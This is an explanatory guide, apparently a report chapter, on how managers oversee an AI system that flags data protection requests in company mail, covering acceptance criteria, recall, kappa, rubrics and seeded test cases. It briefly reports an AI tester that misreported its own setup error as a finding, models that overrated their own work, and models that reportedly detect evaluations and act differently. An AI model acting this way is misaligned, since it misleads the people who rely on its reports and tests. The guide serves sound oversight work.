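The manager has to decide whether the system may keep running, and under what conditions. She rarely has all the information she would like, but a competent manager decides anyway, or says what she needs to know and by when. She then records the evidence, the decision, her reasons, who has to do what, and what would change her mind, clearly enough that a colleague covering for her could follow it.

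The record should also cover decisions not to intervene. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make overseers more attentive but can also backfire. If people have to file a report only when they overrule the system, they may let a doubtful output pass because they fear they cannot justify rejecting it. Requiring a sentence of explanation for either choice largely removes this incentive.

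It is a bad sign when "monitoring continues" appears in the minutes eight months in a row, or when everyone agrees that a system has a problem but each person believes somebody else is dealing with it.

### What each role adds and what specialists can do

Few managers are equally good at all six. The data protection officer contributes most to stating the requirement and weighing the harm to the senders. A compliance manager knows which evidence an auditor or regulator will want and is used to recording decisions. The IT manager can find out which version is running, obtain logs, and tell a real answer from a sales pitch when the supplier talks about servers and updates. A project manager knows what the contract promises and how to get a decision from five departments, but may also have promised a launch date. Sterz and colleagues warn about this kind of role conflict, so the project manager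 should not be the only one to decide whether the system is good enough.

When Gaube and colleagues tried out their template for documenting oversight in four fields, they found that useful answers required people who knew the work, people who knew the technology, and people who knew governance and ethics. A company can therefore spread this expertise across a team, provided the members talk to each other. Each member still needs a basic idea of how AI fails, or they will not recognise what their colleagues need to know.

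Managers can leave some work entirely to specialists. They do not have to build or retrain models, and they should not attempt security testing, in which experts try to manipulate the system or extract data from it. Specialists can also choose the formulas for the metrics, but managers have to stay involved in deciding what the metrics are for. Salgado-Criado points out that some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, so a system cannot satisfy all of them. A statistician can explain what each definition measures, but the people who know the law and the applicants should decide which kind of unfairness the company avoids first.

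### What the frameworks and certificates cover

*Leaders' Competencies and Skills in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Myszak and Filina-Dawidowicz, 2025) reviews research on what managers need to lead AI projects. It derives 15 competencies from 17 articles, narrowed down from 463. The competencies mentioned most often are technological competence and AI literacy, emotional intelligence, and data-driven decision-making. Nine of the 15 are soft skills, such as communication, collaboration and adaptability.

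The ranking shows how often articles mention a skill, not whether leaders who have it do better. No article named more than eight of the 15 skills. Myszak and Filina-Dawidowicz kept creativity and human judgement on the list because they considered them important, although few articles mentioned them. They searched only for open-access articles in English with "leader" in the title. Their subject is introducing AI, which may be why the list has no item for noticing that a system is wrong or for stopping it, though critical thinking and risk awareness are close.

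The best-known certificate for governance staff is probably the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals. It covers the foundations of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI. Candidates have 2 hours and 45 minutes to answer 100 questions, 85 of which are scored. There are no prerequisites, and the pass mark is 300 on a scale up to 500, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained*, a guide by the course provider Training Camp.

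IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) includes a practice question on which three of five items to track once a model is in use: data drift (a change in the inputs over time), data quality, historical training data, internal training processes, and latency and computational metrics. Only drift, data quality and latency concern a running system, so a candidate can find the answer by elimination. These measures are worth knowing, but at the mail company all three could look normal while the system misses requests. The exam can show that a manager knows the vocabulary and the law, which helps with questioning suppliers, but not that she would recognise a missed request.

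ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, offers certificates in AI audit (AAIA) and AI security management (AAISM). Both build on an existing qualification in a related profession. The audit certificate is useful for anyone who has to examine evidence about a system, while the security certificate mostly covers work that a data protection officer can leave to others. The Project Management Institute (PMI) offers the PMI-CPMAI, which covers an AI project from the business problem through the data and the model to its operation. It suits a project manager and gives the most detail on how to state a requirement, with less on what happens years after launch.

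DigComp 3.0, the EU's general framework of digital competence for citizens, now includes AI throughout. It is a reasonable starting point for all staff and for a basic understanding of how AI fails.

The frameworks and certificates are based on expert consensus about what people should know, and the scoping review is based on published literature. The certificate exams test knowledge of the syllabus. Only trials can show whether that knowledge makes anyone better at catching an AI system's errors. An employer can treat a certificate as evidence of some competencies and should test for the others using cases from its own work.

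### Field expertise or technical training?

Writers on oversight disagree about how much technology an overseer has to learn. One view is that knowing the field well and having basic AI literacy is enough. Sterz and colleagues give this view some support. They expect a physician who is experienced in diagnosing a disease to be better at noticing a system's wrong diagnoses, and they think some risks require social or cultural knowledge to assess. They assume only basic technical knowledge, such as how to use a computer. The examples of the girls in the swimming pool and the sarcastic bank customer also support this view, since anyone who understood the business or the language could see what was wrong.

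Others argue that such people will miss problems that no single output reveals. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight increasingly requires technical skills specific to AI, including an understanding of how models behave and where they go wrong, and that it becomes more demanding when several models or agents interact. Many of the executives Salgado-Criado interviewed wanted one person to have both kinds of knowledge. One said that "in the future Data Science should be like Excel 2.0", hoping that every team would learn to analyse its own data as it had once learned to use spreadsheets.

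Neither side has much evidence. Sterz et al. and Gaube et al. argue mainly from theory and earlier research. Salgado-Criado interviewed ten people in spring 2023, three of them directors of data science, and they did not agree on a common set of skills. They spoke mostly about systems that set prices or forecast demand, where a human expert cannot tell whether a single output is right by looking at it.

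That last point explains much of the disagreement. Field expertise with basic AI literacy is enough when an expert can judge the output directly, as with a flagged message or a contract summary. Field expertise also matters most for stating the requirement and weighing harm. A data scientist would do these tasks worse than the data protection officer, even with a deep knowledge of models.

Finding out why performance has changed takes technical training. If the mail system starts missing more requests, the cause may be a new model, a new scanner in the post room, or customers who have started writing with the help of a chatbot. The officer can see that something has changed, but a specialist has to work out which cause is responsible. Systems that make thousands of connected decisions a day, or act faster than anyone can read, also need someone with technical knowledge to build alarms and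 limits in advance. A field expert who only looks at individual results will find most problems too late.

A manager does not need to program to read test results, but a general introduction to AI will not prepare her for a table of error rates. She needs some practice with figures from her own work, which a colleague from statistics or quality control could give her in a few afternoons.

Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may gradually lose the field expertise they need to oversee it, because they get less practice and feedback. At the mail company, new clerks would see only the messages the system flags. After a few years, the data protection team may have nobody who has ever searched a full inbox for requests, unless the company has clerks do it now and then.

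## How does a domain requirement become a test?

A domain requirement describes what an organisation has to achieve in its field, such as answering every data protection request within a month. The mail company cannot test its system against this sentence directly, because people answer the requests and the system only finds them. Managers therefore translate the requirement into acceptance criteria, which are measurable conditions, fixed in advance, that a system must meet before the organisation uses it. This takes six steps:

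1. State the duty or purpose, and the part of it that depends on the system.
2. List the ways in which the system could fail.
3. Rank them by how severe they are, how often they happen and how easily somebody notices.
4. Choose a measure for each failure that matters.
5. Set a limit for each measure.
6. Name the person who may change the limit.

At the mail company, the system's part of the duty is to get each request to the data protection team early enough to leave time for an answer. The data protection officer sits down with colleagues from customer service and IT, and they list what could go wrong:

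| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misses a request | High: the company breaks the law and the sender may come to harm | Unknown before testing | Often nobody, until the sender complains |
| The system flags a request days late | Medium: the team has less time to answer | Rare, mostly after a breakdown | The team, from the date of the mail |
| The system raises a false alarm | Low: a clerk loses a minute | Hundreds a month | The clerk, at once |
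| The hosting company keeps copies of the mail too long | High for some senders | Unknown | Nobody, unless someone checks |

Engineers call this exercise failure mode and effects analysis. They often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three, but the result can mislead. A failure that scores 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection gets 36 points, and so does a trivial one that scores 2, 9 and 2. It is safer to rank by severity first, which puts missed requests at the top, and use the other scores to separate failures that are about equally severe.

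The company chooses two main criteria. The system must find at least 95 percent of the requests, and it may flag no more than 1,000 mails a month. Smaller criteria cover the other failures. For example, a flag must appear within one working day.

The company also records who may change each limit. The head of the legal department may change the 95 percent limit after consulting the data protection officer. The head of the team that reads the flagged mail may change the limit of 1,000. The project manager, who has promised a launch date, may not change either limit.

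### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure the two kinds of error:

- recall = requests the system flagged ÷ all requests
- precision = requests the system flagged ÷ all messages it flagged

If the system finds 190 of the month's 200 requests, its recall is 95 percent and it has missed ten. If it flagged 1,000 messages to find them, its precision is 19 percent, and the other 810 are false alarms. Even with this low precision, at a minute per message the team spends about 17 hours a month on flagged messages, compared with 167 hours to read all 10,000. The company sets its second criterion as a number of messages because it wants to protect the team's time.

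Researchers often combine the two measures into a single score, the F-measure:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, both measures count equally, and a higher β favours recall. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026), which uses language models to draft security requirements, sets β to 2 and describes this as giving recall four times the weight of precision. Even with β at 2, the score would mislead the mail company. Its system, with 95 percent recall and 19 percent precision, scores 0.53. A rival with 75 percent recall and 60 percent precision scores 0.71, although it misses 50 requests a month instead of ten. If the company sets separate limits on missed requests and false alarms, a system can't make up for missing too many requests by raising few false alarms.

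For some other tasks, precision matters more than recall. *ReqSeek* (2026) describes a tool that collects software requirements into datasets for research. It puts precision first because a false alarm contaminates the dataset, while a missed requirement only makes it smaller. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) also puts precision first, for a system that searches satellite images for internal waves, which travel below the surface of the sea. A false alarm wastes an expert's time, but the system has another chance to find a missed wave when it next processes the images, a chance that a misrouted deletion request rarely gets. The study still requires a recall of at least 80 percent, because repeated processing recovers waves missed by chance but not the kinds of wave that the system never detects.

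The mail company also has to consider precision. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) warns that engineers may abandon an automated testing tool if false alarms waste too much of their time. It proposes setting a minimum precision, such as 80 percent, and then measuring the recall the tool can reach. The mail company instead sets the recall and then checks whether the number of flagged mails stays manageable.

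### Why 95 percent is a judgement about risk

The law requires the company to answer every request, including the ten that the system misses. The 95 percent criterion, which is not in the law, only determines how much the company relies on the system and how much it needs other safeguards, such as customer service staff who recognise a request and pass it on.

Most systems of this kind can find more requests if they flag more mail. Suppose a test shows that the mail system could find 98 percent of the requests by flagging 1,900 messages a month. The team would read 900 more messages to find six more requests, or 150 messages for each one. At a minute per message, each extra request would take two and a half hours to find. If the company stays at 95 percent, it has decided that finding one more request is not worth that time.

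A data scientist can work out the figure of 150 messages, but not whether it is acceptable. That depends on what the regulator might do, how much a late answer harms the sender, what else the team could do with the time, and how much risk management will accept. It also depends on how many requests the staff found before the company had the system. A system that finds 95 percent is an improvement if the staff found 85 percent, but worse if they found 99 percent.

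*Adaptive Covariate Acquisition for Minimizing Total Cost of Classification* (2020) makes the same point about medicine. The cost of a false alarm is fairly easy to state, for example as the price of a drug the patient did not need. The cost of a preventable death is much harder to put into numbers, so it is more common in medicine to require a certain recall, often 95 percent. Such a requirement still implies a cost for each missed case, and the paper shows how to calculate it.

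The 95 percent figure is therefore open to argument, and a company that copied it from medicine without doing the calculation would find it hard to defend. The head of legal should be able to explain to a regulator why the figure is not 90 or 99. The decision on whether to keep using the system depends partly on how much it would cost to check more mail or do without the system.

### Building a reference set

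To measure recall, the company needs a reference set, a collection of cases for which experts have settled the right answers. Here, the experts decide which messages are requests. The register of answered requests is not enough because it omits requests that nobody recognised. The company should draw messages from all its incoming mail, including mail that went to customer service.

Only one message in 50 is a request, so a random sample of 500 would contain about ten requests. The company can add known requests, particularly difficult ones such as scanned letters, messages in other languages and requests made on behalf of a relative. The number it needs depends on how certain it wants to be of the test result.

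These additions distort precision. Suppose the system finds 95 percent of requests and wrongly flags 8 percent of other messages. On a reference set with 200 requests and 200 other messages, it would flag 190 requests and 16 others, for a precision of 92 percent. In a normal month, with 9,800 other messages, it would raise 784 false alarms and its precision would be under 20 percent. The satellite study avoids this distortion by calculating precision for the share of real cases that occurs in operation. When a provider quotes a precision figure, a manager should ask how common real cases were in the test.

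Two people from the data protection team label each message without seeing the system's answer or each other's. They then discuss the messages they labelled differently and write down the rule they used to settle each one. The company keeps some of the labelled messages from the provider and from anyone who adjusts the system, because a system tuned on the test cases will look better than it is. In the satellite study, the researchers likewise chose the system's threshold on one set of images and tested it on a second, sealed set.

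### When experts disagree

Two experts can read the same message and reach different conclusions. One may count "Where did you get my address?" as a request because the GDPR entitles people to ask about the source of their data, while the other may see only an angry remark. They may also disagree because they interpret the facts differently or because one of them is tired. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of messages to which both give the same label, but some of that agreement would occur by chance.

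Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose Anna and Ben each label the same 100 messages:

| | Ben: request | Ben: no request |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: request | 20 | 10 |
| Anna: no request | 10 | 60 |

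They agree on 80 of the 100 messages, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them labels 30 percent of the messages as requests. If they had assigned labels at random at these rates, both would say "request" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of messages and "no request" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

The correction matters most when real cases are rare. If Anna and Ben each find two requests among 100 ordinary messages and only one is the same, they agree on 98 percent of the messages, but kappa is only 0.49. Almost all of their agreement is about newsletters and parcel complaints. They agree on only one of the three messages that either of them marked as a request.

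A common convention calls values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", though the statisticians who proposed it in 1977 admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. Comparing the experts' agreement with the recall required of the system is more useful. In the table, Ben found 20 of the 30 messages that Anna considers requests, so his recall measured against her labels is 67 percent. The company cannot sensibly demand 95 percent from a system when its own experts disagree this much, so it first has to define a request more clearly.

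A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right either, because two people can make the same mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem with AI graders. After another model clarified the grading instructions, the graders agreed more with each other but no more with people than before. If Anna trained Ben, someone outside the team should check some of the answers they agreed on.

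### Rubrics for generated text

The mail system gives a yes or no answer. Suppose the company now also wants a language model to draft replies to the requests. There are many good ways to write a reply, so the reviewers cannot compare the draft with a single correct text. A reply can also be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, it might be friendly and well written but give the wrong deadline.

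The usual tool for this is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies one by one. For the draft replies it might include these:

- The reply addresses everything the sender asked for.
- It states the correct deadline.
- It contains no personal data about anyone else.
- It asks for proof of identity only if there is reasonable doubt about who the sender is.
- A reader without legal training can understand it.

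*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) instructs its experts to split any criterion that joins several conditions with "and", so that each condition can get a clear pass or fail. A criterion must also contain the knowledge needed to apply it. "Uses an appropriate form of address" would not help a grader who does not know which form is appropriate.

Criteria written for the individual case work better than general ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that AI graders separated good answers from bad ones better with rubrics people had written for each question than with coarser rubrics or none. Rubrics that a model wrote without examples tended to be generic. Case-specific criteria take a lot of work to write. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations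 in a medical test called HealthBench, or almost ten per conversation. *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of professional tasks, saves some effort by having a language model draft the criteria. Experts then rewrite and weight them, at least one other expert from the field reviews them, and senior experts check about 30 percent of the tasks. A company could write one rubric for each common type of request and add a line or two for unusual cases.

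Managers can find criteria through an error analysis, in which people who know the field read a batch of outputs, say 100 draft replies, and note in their own words what is wrong with each. They sort the notes into groups and count them. If 14 drafts promise to delete invoices that the company must keep for tax purposes, the rubric needs a criterion for this error, which people might not have anticipated. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) used a similar process with experts to develop criteria for answers to scholarly questions, and concluded that such tasks need qualitative methods and expert collaboration.

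*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when developers start without the experts. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with a three-person team building a chatbot to advise university teachers. The developers drafted criteria from online best-practice guides but found them too generic. One developer guessed that such criteria would get them to six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to about nine. The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts, who revised the draft criteria, compared the chatbot's answers with an AI grader's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves. The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but they made only small edits because they could not immediately see how new wording changed the scores.

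The same experts were then supposed to grade the chatbot's answers, but reading each conversation, deciding which criteria applied, and giving and justifying a rating proved so tedious that the developers took over. Szymanski and colleagues studied a single small team, but a manager who asks a data protection officer to grade 300 letters on ten criteria should expect the same problem. It helps to use fewer criteria, with yes or no answers, and to reserve working time for grading.

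Even with a rubric, graders may fall back on general impressions. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds confused criteria with one another and judged similar cases by different methods. Some treated an answer with many sources as credible without checking whether the sources were genuine or relevant. Over the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

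### Criteria change as people grade

An acceptance criterion should be fixed in advance, but people often discover what they want only when they see what a system produces. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool for creating automatic tests. The task was to judge how well a model had picked out the names of people, organisations and other entities in 100 tweets. Grading the outputs helped the participants work out the criteria they needed for grading.

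Some participants added a criterion when they came across a new kind of error. Others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants first required all the extracted names to be proper nouns, but after seeing more results they wanted to require this only of most of them. Several went back to change earlier grades. One participant gave a result a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking the result was bad. Another, unsure how to treat hashtags, said that "it's hard to know until you see it". Two participants graded some results before choosing criteria and found this useful. Another, who had not done this, thought the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first.

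Nine people and one short task cannot show how strong the effect is elsewhere, but later work supports the basic finding. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, argue that nobody can judge a rubric just by reading it. They describe four defects:

- An unfair criterion fails work that does what the task asks.
- An incomplete rubric ignores an important difference between two results.
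- A criterion that every result passes, or every result fails, separates nothing.
- A vague criterion leaves the verdict to whoever happens to be grading.

One example is a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas, while another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. A rubric that checks only whether the totals are correct gives both full marks, although the fixed numbers won't update when someone changes the figures being added. Comparing the two attempts side by side makes it obvious that the rubric should also check whether the totals update.

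Hasanbeig and colleagues built a system that improves rubrics by examining attempted solutions, and tried it on 259 spreadsheet tasks. Under its rubrics, 29.5 percent of wrong results passed, compared with 42.6 percent under rubrics that a model had written from only the task and the original spreadsheet. The system had an advantage because it could also use the differences between the original spreadsheet and the official solution. When it compared attempts by three different models, it changed 20 rubrics that it had accepted after seeing only one attempt. AI reviewers examined 19 of these changes and judged that 11 made the rubric better and 4 made it worse. They also found that the official solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. There is the same reason to doubt experts' answers in a reference set when several capable systems disagree with them.

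The mail company can revise its criteria as it grades drafts and still settle them before the test that decides whether the system passes. The data protection team writes a first version of the rubric, grades perhaps 30 draft replies, compares different drafts for the same request, and revises the rubric. It repeats this until new drafts no longer lead to changes. Then the owner of the criteria approves them, and the team grades a set of drafts that nobody used for the revision. If a new kind of error turns up, the owner can change the rubric again, but the team has to regrade the earlier drafts before comparing results. Otherwise it could mistake a stricter rubric for a worse system. The person who wants the system to pass should not be able to relax a criterion after seeing that it failed.

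### Epoch AI's test against its staff standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research project design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt per task and no human help.

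The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every one of those results or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch had already dropped a simpler chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt.

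In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, the graders noticed that models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying important findings. Models also rated their own results above better ones by people, which is a reason not to let them grade their own work.

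Epoch used few tasks and its own grading standard, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model would draft data protection letters. Its method of grading models on the work it needs done is easier to transfer. Epoch found the 17-point gap this way, and a general benchmark would not have predicted it.

A draft can also have a high average score and still be unacceptable. A reply that meets nine of ten criteria but includes another customer's address scores 90 percent, yet it must not go out. One professional in the study by Shankar and colleagues said that some criteria may fail now and then while others "must absolutely pass". The company should mark the criteria that must always pass in its rubric and count how many drafts meet all of them.

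The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a stricter figure of this sort, the share of freelance projects in which people judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The highest score was 15.8 percent, for Claude Fable 5. It is not directly comparable with Epoch's score because the projects and models differ. But on the same work, the share of drafts that meet every criterion can never be higher than the average share of criteria met, and it is often much lower.

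### Data protection and equal treatment

Some requirements come from the interests of the people whose data the system processes. Managers can look for these in the data protection impact assessment, where any safeguard that depends on the system can become a criterion. If the assessment lists the risk that the hosting company keeps copies of private mail, the criterion might be that the host deletes every message within 24 hours, which the IT manager checks against the deletion logs each quarter. If the risk is that too many employees read about a customer's illness, the company can require that only the data protection team sees the flagged mail.

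To check for equal treatment, the company has to measure recall separately for each group of senders. Suppose 20 of the month's 200 requests arrive as scanned letters. The system finds 12 of them and 178 of the other 180. With 190 found in total, it meets the 95 percent criterion, but its recall for scanned letters is 60 percent. If mostly older customers write by hand, the system serves them worse. The company could add a criterion that recall must be at least 90 percent for scanned letters and for each of the main languages.

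Equal recall is only one meaning of equal treatment. Suppose requests make up 4 percent of messages in one language and 1 percent in another. If the system finds 95 percent of requests in both languages and wrongly flags 8 percent of other messages in both, its precision is 33 percent for the first language and 11 percent for the second. To make precision equal, the company would have to change the recall or the rate of false alarms for at least one language. It chooses equal recall because a missed request harms the sender, while a false alarm mostly takes up a clerk's time. An employer that uses AI to look for fraud among its staff might choose differently, because a false alarm would put an innocent person under suspicion.

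Criteria can also conflict. To check whether the system misses more requests from older people, the company would need to know the senders' ages, and collecting ages just for this check is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rule against gathering more data than necessary. The company can instead test by language and document type, which it can see from the mail, but these are only rough substitutes for age.

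The reference set raises a similar problem, because it contains letters from people who asked the company to delete their data. The team that Szymanski and colleagues observed gave up recording real consultations, partly because of privacy concerns, and had experts chat with a simulated teacher instead. The mail company could rewrite these letters with invented names and details. It would have to keep the spelling mistakes, the digressions and the requests hidden in the last line, or the test would become easier than the real mail.

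The criterion for scanned letters may also conflict with the limit of 1,000 flagged mails. If 400 scanned letters arrive each month, sending all of them to the data protection team would solve the recall problem, but the team already reads almost 1,000 messages. The company can raise the limit and pay for the extra hours, accept a lower recall for typed mail, or ask the provider to improve how the system reads scans and have a person read them until then. The head of legal and the head of the data protection team are responsible for the two limits, so they have to agree, and the impact assessment should record their choice and which senders bear the remaining risk.

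## How can they tell whether the system is performing correctly?

An overseer sees only some of the system's errors. To show how much stays hidden, assume for a moment that somebody knows the right answer for every message the mail company received in one month:

| | Request | No request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 50 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,750 | 9,770 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

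The system classifies 9,930 of the 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 99.3 percent. A system that flagged nothing would reach 98 percent. It catches 180 of the 200 messages it should flag, a recall of 90 percent, and 180 of the 230 messages it flags are correct, a precision of 78 percent. It is far below the company's limit of 1,000 flagged messages a month, but it falls short of the 95 percent recall the company requires.

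In a normal month, the company can fill in only the first row of this table. The system flags 230 messages, and the clerks find that 180 of them are requests. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,770 messages are requests.

### Base rates

The base rate is how common the real cases are among all cases, here 2 percent. Accuracy looks good at a low base rate because almost every message is an easy "no". The base rate also affects precision, as the reference set with its added requests showed. The exact relation is:

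precision = recall × base rate ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false alarm rate is the share of other messages that the system wrongly flags, here 50 ÷ 9,800, or about 0.5 percent. If recall and the false alarm rate stay the same and only the number of requests changes, precision varies widely:

| Requests among 10,000 messages | Found | False alarms | Precision |
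|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 46 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 50 | 78% |
| 20 | 18 | 51 | 26% |

A system that reaches 95 percent in the provider's test could therefore disappoint a company that receives 20 requests a month.

A low base rate also makes misses look negligible. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a paper on software that searches large document collections, defines elusion as the share of real cases among the documents left unretrieved, a measure used mostly in law. The mail system misses a tenth of the requests, but its elusion is only 20 ÷ 9,770, or 0.2 percent. Medical studies usually report the opposite figure, the negative predictive value, which would be 99.8 percent.

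### Looking for missed cases

The data protection officer decides to read a random sample of 300 unflagged messages, which takes her about five hours. Each message has a chance of 20 in 9,770 of being a missed request. The chance that she finds none at all is

(1 − 20/9,770)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54

She is therefore slightly more likely than not to find nothing and conclude that the system misses nothing. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that small samples can make recall look perfect when it is not.

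She can calculate how many misses a clean sample still allows. If *p* is the share of requests among the unflagged messages, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be a surprise, and by convention a surprise is something with a chance of 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

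*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By statisticians' rule of three, if the officer finds no requests in 300 unflagged messages, requests could still make up as much as 1 percent of the unflagged mail, or about 98 messages. If the system had found 180 requests and missed 98, its recall would be 65 percent. After five hours of reading, the officer can say only that recall is probably between 65 and 100 percent.

To show that the system meets the 95 percent criterion, she would have to rule out ten or more misses. By the same rule, she would need to read about 2,900 unflagged messages, which would take nearly 50 hours, and find no requests among them. She can spread the reading over a year by sampling 300 messages a month. In those 3,600 messages, she would find about seven missed requests if the system kept missing 20 a month. However, she would have to wait a year for the combined figure, and it wouldn't show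 any change during that year.

Suppliers sometimes make small samples sound more precise than they are. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) criticises this habit among firms that search documents for lawsuits. A "margin of error of ±5%" at 95 percent confidence just means a random sample of 385 documents, and ±2% means 2,400. These margins do not apply to recall, which depends only on the real cases in the sample. At the mail company, 2,400 random messages would contain about 48 requests. If the system flagged 43 of them, the 95 percent interval for its recall would be 78 to 95 percent, far wider than ±2 points. The paper concludes that such samples may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

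They also object to using recall to certify a single search, because researchers developed the measure to compare methods under equal conditions. This objection is weaker for the mail company, which does the same search every month and can accumulate evidence. But its monthly recall figure will always be an estimate with a wide margin of error.

As with the reference set, whoever reads the sample should not know what the system decided. An officer who knows that the system flagged none of the 300 messages expects to find nothing and may skim. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. The company can mix 50 flagged messages into the sample and hide the flags. If the officer overlooks some of the requests among those 50, finding none in the other 300 is weaker evidence that the system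 missed nothing.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, placed among real work. The data protection team writes 100 requests, sends them in with the ordinary mail over the month, and counts how many the system flags. All 100 help measure recall, the share of requests that the system catches. Only 2 in every 100 randomly chosen messages would help, because the other 98 aren't requests.

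The system flags 90 of them. Another 100 requests would have given a slightly different result, so the company calculates a 95 percent interval. A formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works well for shares close to 100 percent:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of seeded cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 83 to 94 percent. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true recall. This interval lies entirely below the 95 percent criterion, so the system fails.

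It fails narrowly, and the result depends on the formula. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a range of 84 to 96 percent, which would leave the question open, but it is unreliable so close to 100 percent. A direct calculation supports the conclusion that the system fails, because a system with a true recall of 95 percent would find 90 or fewer of 100 requests only about 3 percent of the time.

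Some results leave it unclear whether the system meets the 95 percent criterion. If the system had found 96 of the 100 seeded cases, the interval would run from 90 to 98 percent. The whole interval would lie above 95 percent only if the system found all 100. When the company sets the criterion, it should therefore decide whether the estimate itself or the lower end of the interval has to reach 95 percent. If it chooses the lower end, it should use more seeded cases.

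The result only applies to real mail if the seeded cases resemble real requests. Suppose the system finds 12 of the month's 20 scanned requests and 168 of the other 180, which is a true recall of 90 percent. If the team seeds no scanned letters, it will measure about 93 percent. If half of its seeded cases are scans, it will measure about 77 percent. The seeded cases should therefore contain the same mix of formats, languages and lengths as real requests. Copying old requests from the register would make the test too easy, because the register omits requests that nobody recognised.

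Test messages should also enter where real mail enters, because a test that feeds them directly into the system would miss any losses before that point. Grossman and Cormack point out that the recall of a whole process is the product of the recall of each step. In their example, a keyword search finds 70 percent of the relevant documents, software finds 80 percent of those, and human reviewers recognise 75 percent of what remains, so the whole process finds 42 percent. If the mail company's spam filter removes 3 percent of requests and the system finds 90 percent of the rest, the two together find 87 percent.

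The team needs a confidential list of the seeded cases so that it can remove them before anyone counts them in the statistics or deletes a real customer's data because of them. It should regularly write new ones and send them from different addresses, so that neither the provider nor the software can recognise them. Rao and colleagues mention that some AI models have detected when they were being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in tests. A mail classifier is unlikely to do this, but varying the test messages takes little effort.

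Even good seeded cases cover only the kinds of request the team thought of. Random samples of real mail can reveal others, such as a deletion request typed into an order's delivery instructions, so the company needs both.

### Sampling where the risk is

The officer can get more out of 300 messages by reading more of the mail in which she expects misses. A purely random sample would contain only about 12 scanned letters. She divides the unflagged mail into three groups and reads 100 messages from each:

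| Group | Unflagged messages | Read | Requests found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned letters | 380 | 100 | 2 | 8 |
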